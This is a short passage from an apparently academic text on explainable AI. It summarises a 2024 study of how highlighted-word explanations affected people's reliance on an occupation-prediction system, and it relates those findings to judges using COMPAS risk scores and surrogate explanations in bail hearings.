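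Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to guess someone's occupation from a short biography with the help of an AI system. Highlighting the words behind the system's suggestions did not help participants tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Participants overrode the suggestions more often when the highlighted words were associated with gender, and accepted stereotyped mistakes when the words looked relevant to the job. Age and prior offences will nearly always look relevant in a bail hearing, so explanations that cite them may lead judges to accept mistaken scores too.

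In all three studies, the explanations described the model that had made the predictions. The experiments therefore don't test whether a defendant or judge given an explanation of a surrogate would mistake it for an explanation of COMPAS.
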